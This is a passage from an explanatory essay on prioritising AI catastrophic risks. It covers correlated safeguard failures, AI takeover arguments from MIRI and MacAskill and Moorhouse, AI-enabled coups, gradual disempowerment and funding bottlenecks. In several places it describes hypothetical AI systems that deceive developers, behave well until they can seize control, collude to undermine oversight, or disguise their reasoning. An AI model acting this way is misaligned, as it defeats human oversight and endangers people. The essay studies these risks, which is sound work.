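Most cases probably fall between these extremes. When a strong safeguard is four times as strong as the weak one and the weights are equal, a small improvement to the weak one is worth 4^(1−ρ) times as much as the same improvement to the strong one. This ratio is 1 for the average (ρ = 1), 4 for the geometric mean (ρ = 0), 16 at ρ = −1, and 4,096 at ρ = −5. At ρ = −5, looking for the weakest safeguard is almost all that matters.

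The survival probabilities of the three catastrophes in the earlier example multiply, as the terms in a geometric mean do. These probabilities are 0.80, 0.95 and 0.95, so the largest is only about 1.2 times the smallest. Because they are so close together, adding up small independent risks gives nearly the right answer, even though the exact rule is a product.

Knowing that a case sits at one end of the scale isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget. With the databases, if one safeguard is cheaper to improve than the others and stays cheaper, the company should spend everything on it. With the vault, once the weak lock is as strong as the others, the company would have to improve all three together.

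ρ would be hard to measure for AI safeguards, because nobody can observe many disasters and compare them. If every improvement costs the same, this doesn't matter much, because raising the weak safeguard is the best choice, or equal best, in every row of the table. If raising the weak safeguard costs three times as much as raising a strong one, the best choice depends on ρ. Raising the weak one is a poor choice under the average, slightly better than the alternative under the geometric mean, and the only useful choice under the minimum.

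The formula doesn't fit safeguards that back each other up. If a thief had to get through all three doors one after another, the chance of stopping him would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2), or 0.968. V can't be that high, because it never exceeds the strength of the strongest safeguard, which here is 0.8. A security team should therefore find out whether its safeguards protect separate entrances or the same one before it estimates ρ.

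### When safeguards fail together

The calculation for the three doors assumes that the locks fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this assumption matters. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they will all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

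A small amount of dependence between safeguards can greatly increase the total risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared cause disables all ten safeguards, and that otherwise they fail independently. Each one can still fail 10% of the time overall, but the chance that all ten fail is now about 1%, a hundred million times higher than if they were fully independent. The shared cause is then the binding constraint, because halving its probability would halve the total risk, while adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would achieve almost nothing.

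Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and easy to add to current training methods. In one, people rate a model's answers; in another, an AI rates them; and in the last, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities advance extremely far or in sudden jumps.
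- The model learns early in training to deceive its developers.
- Narrow training on a harmful task causes bad behaviour elsewhere.
- Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

The three techniques could fail in the same ways, except that AI systems might also collude to undermine the two that use more than one AI. A laboratory that used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques would give.

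Competition helps explain why laboratories might rely on them anyway. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses in the comparison would both make AI systems considerably more expensive or less capable. Dung and Mai think private laboratories are unlikely to accept this because they would risk falling behind their rivals, and suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to try these techniques.

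They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to a more reliable one with familiar weaknesses. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, would reduce the total risk to 5%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, but independently, would reduce it to 2%. Ranking the two new safeguards by their individual reliability would therefore put them in the wrong order.

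Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. They judged whether each technique was vulnerable to each condition, but not how likely the conditions are. The comparison is good evidence that counting safeguards can mislead, but a laboratory can't use it to work out how much its own safeguards overlap.

### When risks share a cause

Shared causes affect separate catastrophes differently. Suppose the earlier risks of 20%, 5% and 5% all depend on whether AI developers are racing one another. The chance of a race is 50%, and the risks are independent of one another both with a race and without one.

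| | Race | No race | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large risk | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Each small risk | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Probability of survival | 0.538 | 0.931 | 0.735 |

The average risks are the same as before, but the probability of survival is slightly higher, at 0.735 instead of 0.722, because the catastrophes now tend to occur in the same possible futures, which leaves more futures with none. A shared cause raises the total risk when disaster requires every safeguard to fail, but lowers it slightly when any one catastrophe is enough to end civilisation.

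More importantly, funders can now work on the shared cause itself. Halving the chance of a race would raise the probability of survival by 0.098, compared with 0.085 for halving the large risk. Ending the race would also do more good than eliminating the large risk. A funder who ranked the three catastrophes separately would miss this option, because the race isn't on the list. But ending a race may be much harder than reducing any one of its dangers.

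Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such causes risk factors. They give the example of regional wars, which make countries less willing to cooperate against other threats even if the wars don't spread. They leave open whether working on risk factors is more effective than working on specific risks.

One risk can also lead to another. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces six risks one at a time, from cause to harm, but warns that real risks are more entangled. An AI race might increase tension between countries until an authoritarian government used AI to launch a cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons. Chin doesn't estimate how likely such a sequence is.

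The deadliest accident in aviation history, a 1977 collision between two planes on a runway in Tenerife, happened in a similar way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain that a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to Tenerife, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway used for take-off. A safety review of runway collisions would probably not have considered terrorism at another airport.

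Solving one problem can also aggravate another. Restricting travel during a pandemic slows the disease, but it may slow research on a treatment. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which parts of the world could best withstand global catastrophes, finds that no place is resilient against all of them. It also finds that many helpful features are in tension with each other, so preparing for one catastrophe can involve trade-offs with preparing for another.

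AI policy has the same difficulty. Putting all advanced AI development under one government project might end the race between companies, but it would also give that government extraordinary power. In the original example with independent risks, suppose a policy halved the large risk but raised one of the small ones from 5% to 10%. The gain in survival would fall from 0.090 to 0.048. The policy would still be worthwhile unless the small risk rose above about 16%.

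### Decisive and accumulative risk

The examples so far treat each catastrophe as a distinct event with its own probability. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that AI could destroy civilisation without any such event. In a decisive catastrophe, an extremely capable AI abruptly causes extinction or permanent collapse. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived.

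Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

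Ranking risks one at a time can miss the danger they pose together. Suppose society begins with 100 points of resilience and needs 30 to recover from a blackout. Manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights each remove 15 points. Any one of them would leave 85 points, so an analyst who assessed each separately would conclude that none was an existential risk. All five together would leave 25, which is too few to recover from the blackout, and society would collapse.

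The analyst could instead ask what would happen if society solved only one of the five problems. Society would then have 40 points and recover. Solving any one problem would therefore prevent the collapse, so each deserves the top score. This method is better for choosing what to do, but it can't rank the five problems. If the numbers were known exactly, society should solve the problem that is cheapest to solve. Since they aren't, it would be wise to solve more than one.

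The collapse also has no single cause that an organisation could concentrate on. Protecting the power grids would prevent this blackout, but a weakened society would remain vulnerable to a pandemic or a banking crisis.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover, and replies that the modern world is much more connected. The COVID-19 pandemic showed this when a local outbreak disrupted economies around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered.

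Chin offers the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. Automated trading had spread through the American market over several years. One very large sale then set off selling by other algorithms, and shares briefly lost almost $1 trillion in value. The crash shows how a slow change can make a system vulnerable to a sudden failure. But prices rebounded within half an hour, so people recovered from this failure too.

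Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms and predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real and that a model that ignores it would miss important dangers. That is a good reason to monitor how harms interact, but it doesn't show that monitoring would work. The imagined scenario is also not a pure test of whether minor harms could add up to a catastrophe, because it includes deadlier engineered pathogens and a cyberattack on three continents, which most people would already put near the top of a list of separate risks.

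The distinction still matters for policy, because the two kinds of risk call for different institutions. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI for decisive risk, similar to the international controls on nuclear weapons. Kasirzadeh's proposal for accumulative risk is a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. A government could do both. The bodies in the network would need to know how much damage society can absorb before it stops recovering, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet have good methods for working this out.

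## Whether solving alignment would settle the other risks

Some people who work on AI safety think one risk outweighs all the others. They expect companies to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, and they fear it will take control of the world from humanity. People in the field call this AI takeover. The argument for concentrating on it has four steps:

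1. Takeover by misaligned AI is likely, and nobody could undo it.
2. If it happens, work on other risks will have been wasted.
3. If humanity avoids it, aligned and very capable AI can solve the other problems.
4. Nearly all effort should therefore go into alignment, or into stopping AI development until researchers have solved it.

If all four steps are right, misalignment is a dominant risk no matter how real the other dangers are, because work on them is either useless or unnecessary.

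*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes this "all or nothing" view as common among people who expect superintelligence, and argues against it. The best-known defenders of the claims about takeover are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on the claim that aligned AI would solve everything else. In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the book's online supplement, they describe the choice of whose values an AI should follow as a problem "we would love to have". They call the question "moot" for now, because nobody can give a superintelligence any particular goal. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer might bring "abundance and flourishing". That,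 too, is a weaker claim than saying it would deal with every other risk. Someone could therefore reject the third step and still agree with MIRI about what to do now.

### How likely takeover is, and whether anyone could undo it

The case for expecting takeover starts with how developers train AI. They adjust a neural network repeatedly until its answers score well, rather than writing its goals by hand, and it may learn to score well for reasons they didn't intend. MIRI's *The Problem* compares this with human evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which once led them to nutritious food and now leads them to junk food. In a similar example from AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an AI that had learned to win people's approval might, once powerful enough, drug them to make them express happiness.

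Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. MIRI therefore expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to remove humanity as a rival, whatever those goals are. Testing might not reveal the danger, because an AI could behave well until it had a real chance to take over. Developers would have to succeed on the first attempt, without the failures that usually teach engineers how to make a technology safe.

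As a lower bound, MIRI imagines a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, which gives each of them about 200 years of thinking every week. If AI becomes that capable and takes over, it is hard to see how people could regain control, so the claim that a takeover would be permanent is more secure than any estimate of how likely one is.

MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Other estimates vary widely, and all of these figures, including MIRI's, are personal judgements about something that has never happened. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as saying both that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within 20 years and that the risk is more than 50%. In 2023 Jan Leike, who was then leading OpenAI's work on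 aligning superintelligence, put the figure between 10% and 90%.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, accepts that the book's argument has some force but says it doesn't justify such confidence. In one of the reply's hopeful scenarios, developers create a trustworthy AI that can replace human researchers, and this AI solves the rest of the alignment problem. MIRI thinks plans to use unaligned AIs to help align superintelligence are unsound. The disagreement is largely about whether AI will become good at alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to trust with that work.

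MacAskill and Moorhouse think there are reasonable arguments that AI takeover would happen without a concerted effort to prevent it, and they think people still neglect the problem. But they reject the idea that it should crowd out all work on other AI risks.

### What takeover would do to the value of other work

A new law against election fraud would be useless after an AI takeover, but a funder has to decide on funding it without knowing whether a takeover will happen. The possibility of a takeover reduces the expected value of work on other risks, but not to zero unless a takeover is certain.

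Suppose that if humanity avoids takeover, it still has a 20% chance of ruining its future in some other way, such as a permanent dictatorship. A good future requires avoiding both, so its chance is the product of the chances of avoiding each, as with the separate catastrophes in the previous section. The table shows how many percentage points each improvement would add to the chance of a good future.

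| Chance of takeover | Cutting it by one point adds | Cutting the other risk by one point adds | Takeover work is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.9 times as much |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 times as much |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 times as much |
| 99% | 0.80 | 0.01 | 80 times as much |

Even someone who puts the chance of takeover at 90% should fund work on the other risks if it costs less than an eighth as much per percentage point of risk reduced. At 99%, that work would have to cost less than an eightieth as much, and it would be reasonable to stop looking for work that inexpensive.

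The cost of reducing each risk by a percentage point matters because the beliefs that make takeover seem likely also make alignment research seem less productive. Suppose £100 million spent on alignment research would cut a 90% chance of takeover by only 0.1 points, because the problem is so hard, while the same money would cut the other risk by two points. The alignment research would add 0.08 points to the chance of a good future, and the other work would add 0.20.

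MIRI's own pessimism is of this kind. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could find a safe solution, partly because too few experts could tell good proposals from bad ones. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

This is why MIRI puts its hopes in stopping development. Suppose a campaign costing the same £100 million would raise the chance of an effective worldwide ban by one percentage point, and a ban would reduce the chance of takeover from 90% to 10%. The campaign would then cut the overall chance of takeover by 0.8 points and add 0.64 points to the chance of a good future, over three times as much as the other work. On these figures, the money is still best spent on preventing takeover, but through politics and diplomacy instead of alignment research. The fourth step of the argument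 joins two policies with "or", so a funder who accepts it still has to choose between them.

Some work on other risks also brings benefits before any takeover. Better defences against cyberattacks would protect hospitals next year, whatever happens in ten years. They might also make it harder for a misaligned AI to break into computer systems.

Solving alignment would also make work on the other risks more valuable, as in the previous section's example of two 90% risks. But if people could safely leave those risks until alignment was solved, this would be no reason to start on them early. MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper is mainly about whether it is safe to wait.

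### A century of problems in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimated in 2025 that each year AI companies can run models of a given ability about ten times as efficiently and have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on. Together, these gains would let AI do about 25 times as much research each year as the year before. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If both trends continue until AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will then grow far faster than it ever has.

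People and institutions would not speed up to match the pace of events. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, in which case the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

They call a development a "grand challenge" if how we handle it would significantly affect the value of present and future life. Their ten headings appear below, with examples from the paper and why they think people might need to start work before superintelligence can help.

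| Grand challenge | Example | Reason to start early |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned AI disempowers humanity. | The danger comes before the help. |
| Highly destructive technologies | Someone releases an engineered disease or a swarm of insect-sized drones. | The danger comes before the help. |
| Concentration of power | A leader builds an army of loyal robots. | The danger comes before the help, and chances to prevent it will disappear. |
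| Value lock-in | A regime preserves its ideology in AI systems that never change their minds. | Chances to prevent it will disappear. |
| AI agents and digital minds | Companies create vast numbers of AIs that may be able to suffer. | Chances to set good rules will disappear. |
| Space governance | One country seizes most of the resources beyond Earth. | Chances to set good rules will disappear. |
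| New competitive pressures | Countries that ignore safety grow faster than careful ones. | Chances to prevent it will disappear. |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI produces persuasive arguments for false claims. | The danger comes before the help. |
| Abundance | AI creates enormous wealth, but only a few people benefit. | Not classified |
| Unknown unknowns | A discovery overturns people's plans. | Not classified |

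The third step of the alignment-first argument is that aligned AI could handle all of the challenges, so one serious challenge that can't wait would make that step false. A long list doesn't refute the argument by itself, because the paper doesn't estimate the probability of each challenge and some might turn out to be minor.

### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people should leave some problems to later AI. For example, if AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, it will overtake today's slow manual searches. They also see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in these areas.

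By their reasoning, a problem can wait if capable AI will arrive early enough for people to apply its solution before the damage becomes permanent. Suppose AI that could carry out a coup arrives in 2030, AI that could design excellent laws against coups arrives in 2031, and parliaments need two years to pass those laws. The laws would come into force in 2033, three years after AI became able to carry out a coup.

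Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives usually keep their jobs for years, so whoever is in charge when superintelligence arrives may be hard to replace. Early rules can also last a long time. In 2025, the last significant agreement on the use of outer space was nearly 60 years old, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new ones by around 2027.

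Another reason to act early is that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of being the first to build superintelligence and China has a 20% chance, and the winner will control all the world's resources. They could agree to split the resources 80 to 20 whoever wins. If the value a country gets from resources rises with the square root of the amount, the split is better for both:

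| | Value of the agreed share | Expected value of racing for everything |
|---|---|---|
| United States | √0.8 = 0.89 | 0.80 |
| China | √0.2 = 0.45 | 0.20 |

Once one country has won, it has no selfish reason to share. A superintelligence could draft a better treaty than any diplomat, but by then the winner would have lost interest in signing one. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible would be very difficult, so this example shows only that a deal could benefit both countries, and they might still fail to reach one.

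Work done now could also make useful AI available sooner, and even a few months might matter during very rapid change. Governments could let civil servants who handle sensitive information use advanced models, and researchers could collect the data needed to train AI for particular problems.

### When the aligned AI belongs to someone else

The word "aligned" can mean that an AI does what its operator wants, or that it acts for the good of everyone. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith bases his definition on avoiding loss of control and gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, neither of which determines who gives the AI its orders. Tetraspace argues in *Alignment to Evil* that an organisation that solves alignment can choose what its superintelligence will aim for, and may not choose the common good.

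*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines one form of this danger, in which a small group might use AI to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that AI would make this easier because it could replace the officials, police and soldiers dictators currently depend on, who can refuse orders or change sides. A leader who orders 10,000 soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that many of them will refuse, which would not be a concern with 10,000 obedient drones.

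A person who isn't already in charge of the army could also lead a coup. Someone at the company that builds the army's AI could insert secret instructions, or a foreign government could take control through a cyberattack. A leading AI company might even use robots to build a new army. In these cases the AI may be perfectly aligned with the person commanding it, and better alignment in this sense would make the coup more likely to succeed.

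MacAskill and Moorhouse think the danger of an AI-assisted coup would probably arrive before the danger of AI takeover. An AI helping a president or chief executive seize power could be less capable than one acting alone, because it would start with the money, equipment and legal authority that the other would have to acquire. If the coup succeeded, later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because the people who had seized power would control the superintelligence.

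Someone who favours alignment first could reply that AI should be aligned with better aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly recommend that developers train their systems to refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones, and decide in advance what an AI should do if a president's orders seem to conflict with the constitution. Methods for finding hidden goals in a misaligned AI might also find secret instructions to obey one person. Part of the work on coups is therefore alignment work. But somebody has to make developers adopt these rules and check that they do, and a government planning a coup would try to remove the rules.

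Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, goes further and argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence gives, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI ever escapes control. He therefore worries that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, solving alignment could make some of the other risks worse. Whether it does depends on how much alignment research also makes AI more useful, which will differ from one technique to another.

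### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any AI or dictator seizing it. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, competition has mostly served people well because economies, governments and cultures needed human participation. If AI removes that need, people may voluntarily hand over one task after another to more competent systems until they have little influence left.

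A hypothetical bank lets AI approve its loans. Customers get cheaper loans, so rival banks must do the same or lose business. The banks then let AI choose their investments, and the regulator starts using AI because its staff can no longer follow what the banks are doing. Eventually no person understands the financial system well enough to change its direction, even though nobody has disobeyed an instruction and every AI system may be aligned with the organisation that runs it.

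This resembles the accumulative risk in the previous section, except that it needs no final shock. It is a problem for the alignment-first argument because each handover to AI makes sense for the organisation that makes it. A bank that refused to use AI would lose customers without changing the outcome.

Aligned AI might still help by warning people where these decisions were leading, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI diplomats might broker agreements that people could not reach by themselves. But the banks and their regulators would have to ask for this help and accept the advice while they still had the power to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials already choose advisers partly for loyalty, when they could listen to impartial experts.

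Gradual disempowerment is also less certain to be permanent than a takeover by superintelligence. If AI systems continued to obey people, a government could in principle order them to return some decisions to people, though this would become harder as people lost the skills to make those decisions.

### Whether the other questions are a distraction

MIRI's main reply is that MacAskill and Moorhouse are planning for a situation that won't occur. *The Problem* argues that developers are nowhere near able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence, and that a dictator who built one would die along with everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the danger of concentrated power seriously, and warned in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that one to ten AI minds might end up deciding almost everything. But he said that "right now, nobody" gets to choose the values of those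 minds, because alignment remains unsolved.

This is a good reply to worries about who will command superintelligence. It is much weaker against coups that use less capable AI, because people can already get such systems to follow instructions most of the time. A system that follows military orders reliably for a few weeks might be enough for a coup planner, who doesn't need an AI whose goals will remain stable as it becomes far more intelligent than people.

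Yudkowsky and Soares also object on political grounds, writing that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity except the survival of humanity". Countries that disagree about religion, democracy or the distribution of wealth can still agree that they don't want to die, so a treaty that tries to settle those other questions may fail. They think discussing how to use superintelligence is dangerous in itself, because it encourages leaders to see the technology as a prize and race to build it.

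If American and Chinese leaders don't yet think of superintelligence as a prize, negotiating the proposed deal to share it might give them the idea. But if they are already racing for it, a promise to share would give them less reason to race. The objection also applies mainly to treaties and public campaigns, since a philanthropist can fund research on coup prevention without adding anything to a treaty.

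### Stopping development

A halt would deal with more of the grand challenges than alignment research would. Most of them come from very rapid progress, so delaying superintelligence would delay them too. Keep The Future Human, a campaign against building AI that can replace people, predicts that such AI will cause widespread job losses and concentrate economic and political power in a few hands. People who worry mainly about these harms could support a halt even if they doubted that AI would ever take over.

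People worried about coups might disagree with MIRI about when a halt to AI progress should end. MIRI wants it to last "until ASI can be made alignable" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The danger of human power grabs would then return, perhaps in a worse form, because superintelligence would obey its owner. Those worried about coups would want governments to use the halt to build safeguards, and would not end it just because researchers had solved alignment. A halt would also do little about fraud, cyberattacks and other harms from existing AI.

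Enforcing a halt might itself concentrate power. MIRI thinks a halt would require a worldwide ban and tight control of the things needed to build superintelligence. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post that looks back from an imagined future, describes this as a choice between control and distribution. Some risks are reasons to restrict access to advanced models and research, while others, such as concentration of power, are reasons to spread access widely and make laboratories and governments more open. According to the post, neither extreme is likely to work well.

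MacAskill and Moorhouse want to slow the most rapid period of change. They suggest that faster progress on algorithms now could leave less room for sudden improvement later, and so spread the change over a longer time. This makes some sense if the main danger is that institutions can't keep up. But MIRI says nobody can easily predict the point at which AI becomes too powerful to stop, and on that view deliberately moving towards it faster would be reckless.

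Other measures also reduce one risk but worsen another. Granting AI systems legal rights might give them less reason to seize power by force, but it could restrict the methods researchers use to align them and make a gradual loss of human control more likely. An organisation that considered only takeover, or only AI welfare, would miss some of these drawbacks.

### What would make each side right

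The choice depends on how hard alignment is and how much time will pass between the first AI that could help people seize power and the arrival of superintelligence.

| Difficulty of alignment | Time before superintelligence | Where most effort should go |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard to solve before companies build superintelligence | Any | A halt, if governments can achieve one |
| Hard, but more research would help a lot | Weeks or months | Alignment research |
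| Hard, but more research would help a lot | Several years | Alignment research, with early work on coups and other problems that can't wait |
| Easy enough that companies will probably solve it anyway | Several years | The other problems |

A short interval before superintelligence favours working on alignment first, because it leaves little time for coups that use weaker AI and superintelligence would soon be available to help with the other risks. But this argument holds only if the people who control the superintelligence are willing to share power. If one ambitious person controls it, a short interval makes matters worse by giving everyone else less time to respond. The case for putting alignment first therefore depends on assumptions about politics as well as timing and difficulty.

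MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument can hold even if takeover is likely, as long as some serious problems must be addressed before trustworthy superintelligence arrives and work on them takes little enough effort to be worthwhile despite the chance that a takeover makes it useless. Concentration of power is their best example, because people can use AI to help stage a coup before it becomes superintelligent, and a successful coup would be hard to reverse. Their case is weaker for dangers that would arrive late, such as advanced nanotechnology.

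Alignment may be too hard to solve and a halt politically impossible. If so, more money for either would achieve almost nothing, and work on other risks could be the best use of the next pound even if takeover were 90% likely. MIRI disagrees because it believes governments could still agree to a ban.

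## Claims that one scarce input holds back AI safety work

In 2026, people who work on AI safety named at least three inputs as the one in shortest supply: political will, talent and the capacity of institutions. Each view implies a different use for additional funding. A funder who thinks political will is scarcest might pay for meetings with ministers, while one who thinks talent is scarcest might pay to recruit managers.

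A few years earlier, someone who had just been to their first effective altruism conference tried applying Goldratt's theory of constraints, which is built around a single bottleneck, to alignment research. They had assumed that the field lacked good ideas. At the conference they heard from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, that the field needed to test its abstract ideas by making them concrete, and that it had too few experienced people to mentor everyone who wanted to join. That suggested two bottlenecks, one in training researchers and one in producing useful results. More people and better thinking would both plausibly have helped, which didn't fit the theory. The attendee decided that the theory was less useful than it had seemed, and that it was better to ask where extra effort would achieve most. They also suspected that governance might eventually become the constraint.

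### Political will

*The bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) is a post by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank. Political will here roughly means how many of the people who write, enforce and comment on AI policy understand the danger and are ready to act on it.

According to this argument, useful safety practices already exist, but companies don't adopt them and governments don't enforce them, even though a serious regulatory regime would probably remove most of the risk. Few officials believe the problem exists because hardly anyone has discussed it with them, since people in the field gain more status from research than from advocacy. Extra effort would therefore do more good in advocacy than in research.

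There is fairly good evidence that known measures go unused. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice found at any of its competitors would score 59%. The American government's AI Action Plan mentions DNA synthesis screening, in which firms that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences, but screening was still not compulsory in mid-2026. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the risk from misalignment, but he has become far less hopeful that companies have the time or appetite to adopt many of them.

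SaferAI's scores also limit the claim about easy gains. Copying the best existing practices would raise Anthropic's score by 24 points but leave it 41 points short of full marks, and some of the remaining points may require research. CeSIA's head accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and applies the claim only to present and near-term AI.

One of the post's examples fits its argument poorly. Anthropic has more than once accidentally trained models on their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. This can teach a model to make its reasoning look harmless, so people can no longer use it to catch bad behaviour. A company that repeats such an accident may lack good procedures, even if it is willing to be careful.

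The evidence about what officials believe is thinner. CeSIA's head estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk, but the estimate relies heavily on personal experience of meetings. A search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI found the word "takeover" in only one and explicit mentions of existential risk in under 1%. However, the search matched exact words, and about 7% of the submissions raised loss of control in some form.

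Officials may also have heard the argument and rejected it. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, said after an AI summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles treat talk of very powerful AI as impolite and even slightly discrediting. If he is right, further meetings will change fewer minds than the post suggests, unless officials trust the new messengers more than the earlier ones.

The post argues that the field underinvests in advocacy, citing a 2025 estimate that American AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. Its author would prefer equal numbers, or three advocates for each researcher. Reaching equal numbers without hiring anyone would mean moving about 73 researchers into advocacy. The estimate deserves some caution because it came from an advocacy group that had failed to get funding. Other figures also suggest that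 advocates are outnumbered. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 84 meetings on AI with industry and 12 with civil society.

These numbers suggest that advocacy is neglected, but they don't measure how much effect more advocacy would have. The post cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best-tested methods of persuasion, moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. It concludes that advocates must repeat themselves. That may be right, but repetition means more work for each mind changed.

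### What more political will would buy

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, has estimated how much the risk of AI takeover depends on the world's level of effort. He also contributed to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The table uses Greenblatt's levels of effort and Zvi Mowshowitz's descriptions from *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

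| Plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down, and each checks that the other complies. |
| B | The United States tries to sabotage rival projects to gain time. |
| C | The leading company uses up its lead to work on safety. |
| D | Companies race, while perhaps ten people inside each one try to put safety measures in place. |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of takeover at about 45% under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A. He later raised the Plan A estimate to about 19%, although he thinks a nearly ideal version would carry roughly half that risk. This change lowers the estimated risk reduction from moving from Plan D to Plan A from about 38 percentage points to about 26.

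Plan C requires a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough notes by Greenblatt and a colleague, takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even then. That is hard to reconcile with a risk of only 45% under the less careful Plan D. All of these figures are personal judgements, so relying too heavily on the differences between them would be a mistake.

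The 26 points estimate what the whole of Plan A would achieve, so they are also not the shadow price of political will. A funder needs to know how much a little more political will would raise the chance of getting Plan A. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%. The example below assumes that the chance is 10% and that the world otherwise follows Plan D. Its costs and effects are invented.

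| Use of £10 million | Effect | Cut in overall takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| Successful campaign | Plan A becomes one percentage point more likely | 0.26 points |
| Weaker campaign | Plan A becomes half a point more likely | 0.13 points |
| Safety research | Risk under Plan D falls from 45% to 44.8% | 0.18 points |

Research is a better choice than the weaker campaign but a worse one than the stronger campaign, so someone could accept all of Greenblatt's estimates and still not know whether to fund research or a campaign.

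Part of Plan A's benefit also comes from giving researchers more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours that a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if people did all the research themselves. Even under Plan A, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

People who agree that political will is scarce may want to use it differently. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development. The AI Futures Project worries that an agreement to shut it down would be unstable.

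### Talent

AI safety leaders who attended the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026 broadly agreed in their memos that the field had enough funding but was short of talent. "Talent" could mean many things. One attendee wanted to prioritise experienced people who could start and lead competent organisations, and thought most existing fellowships served as internship programmes for AI laboratories.

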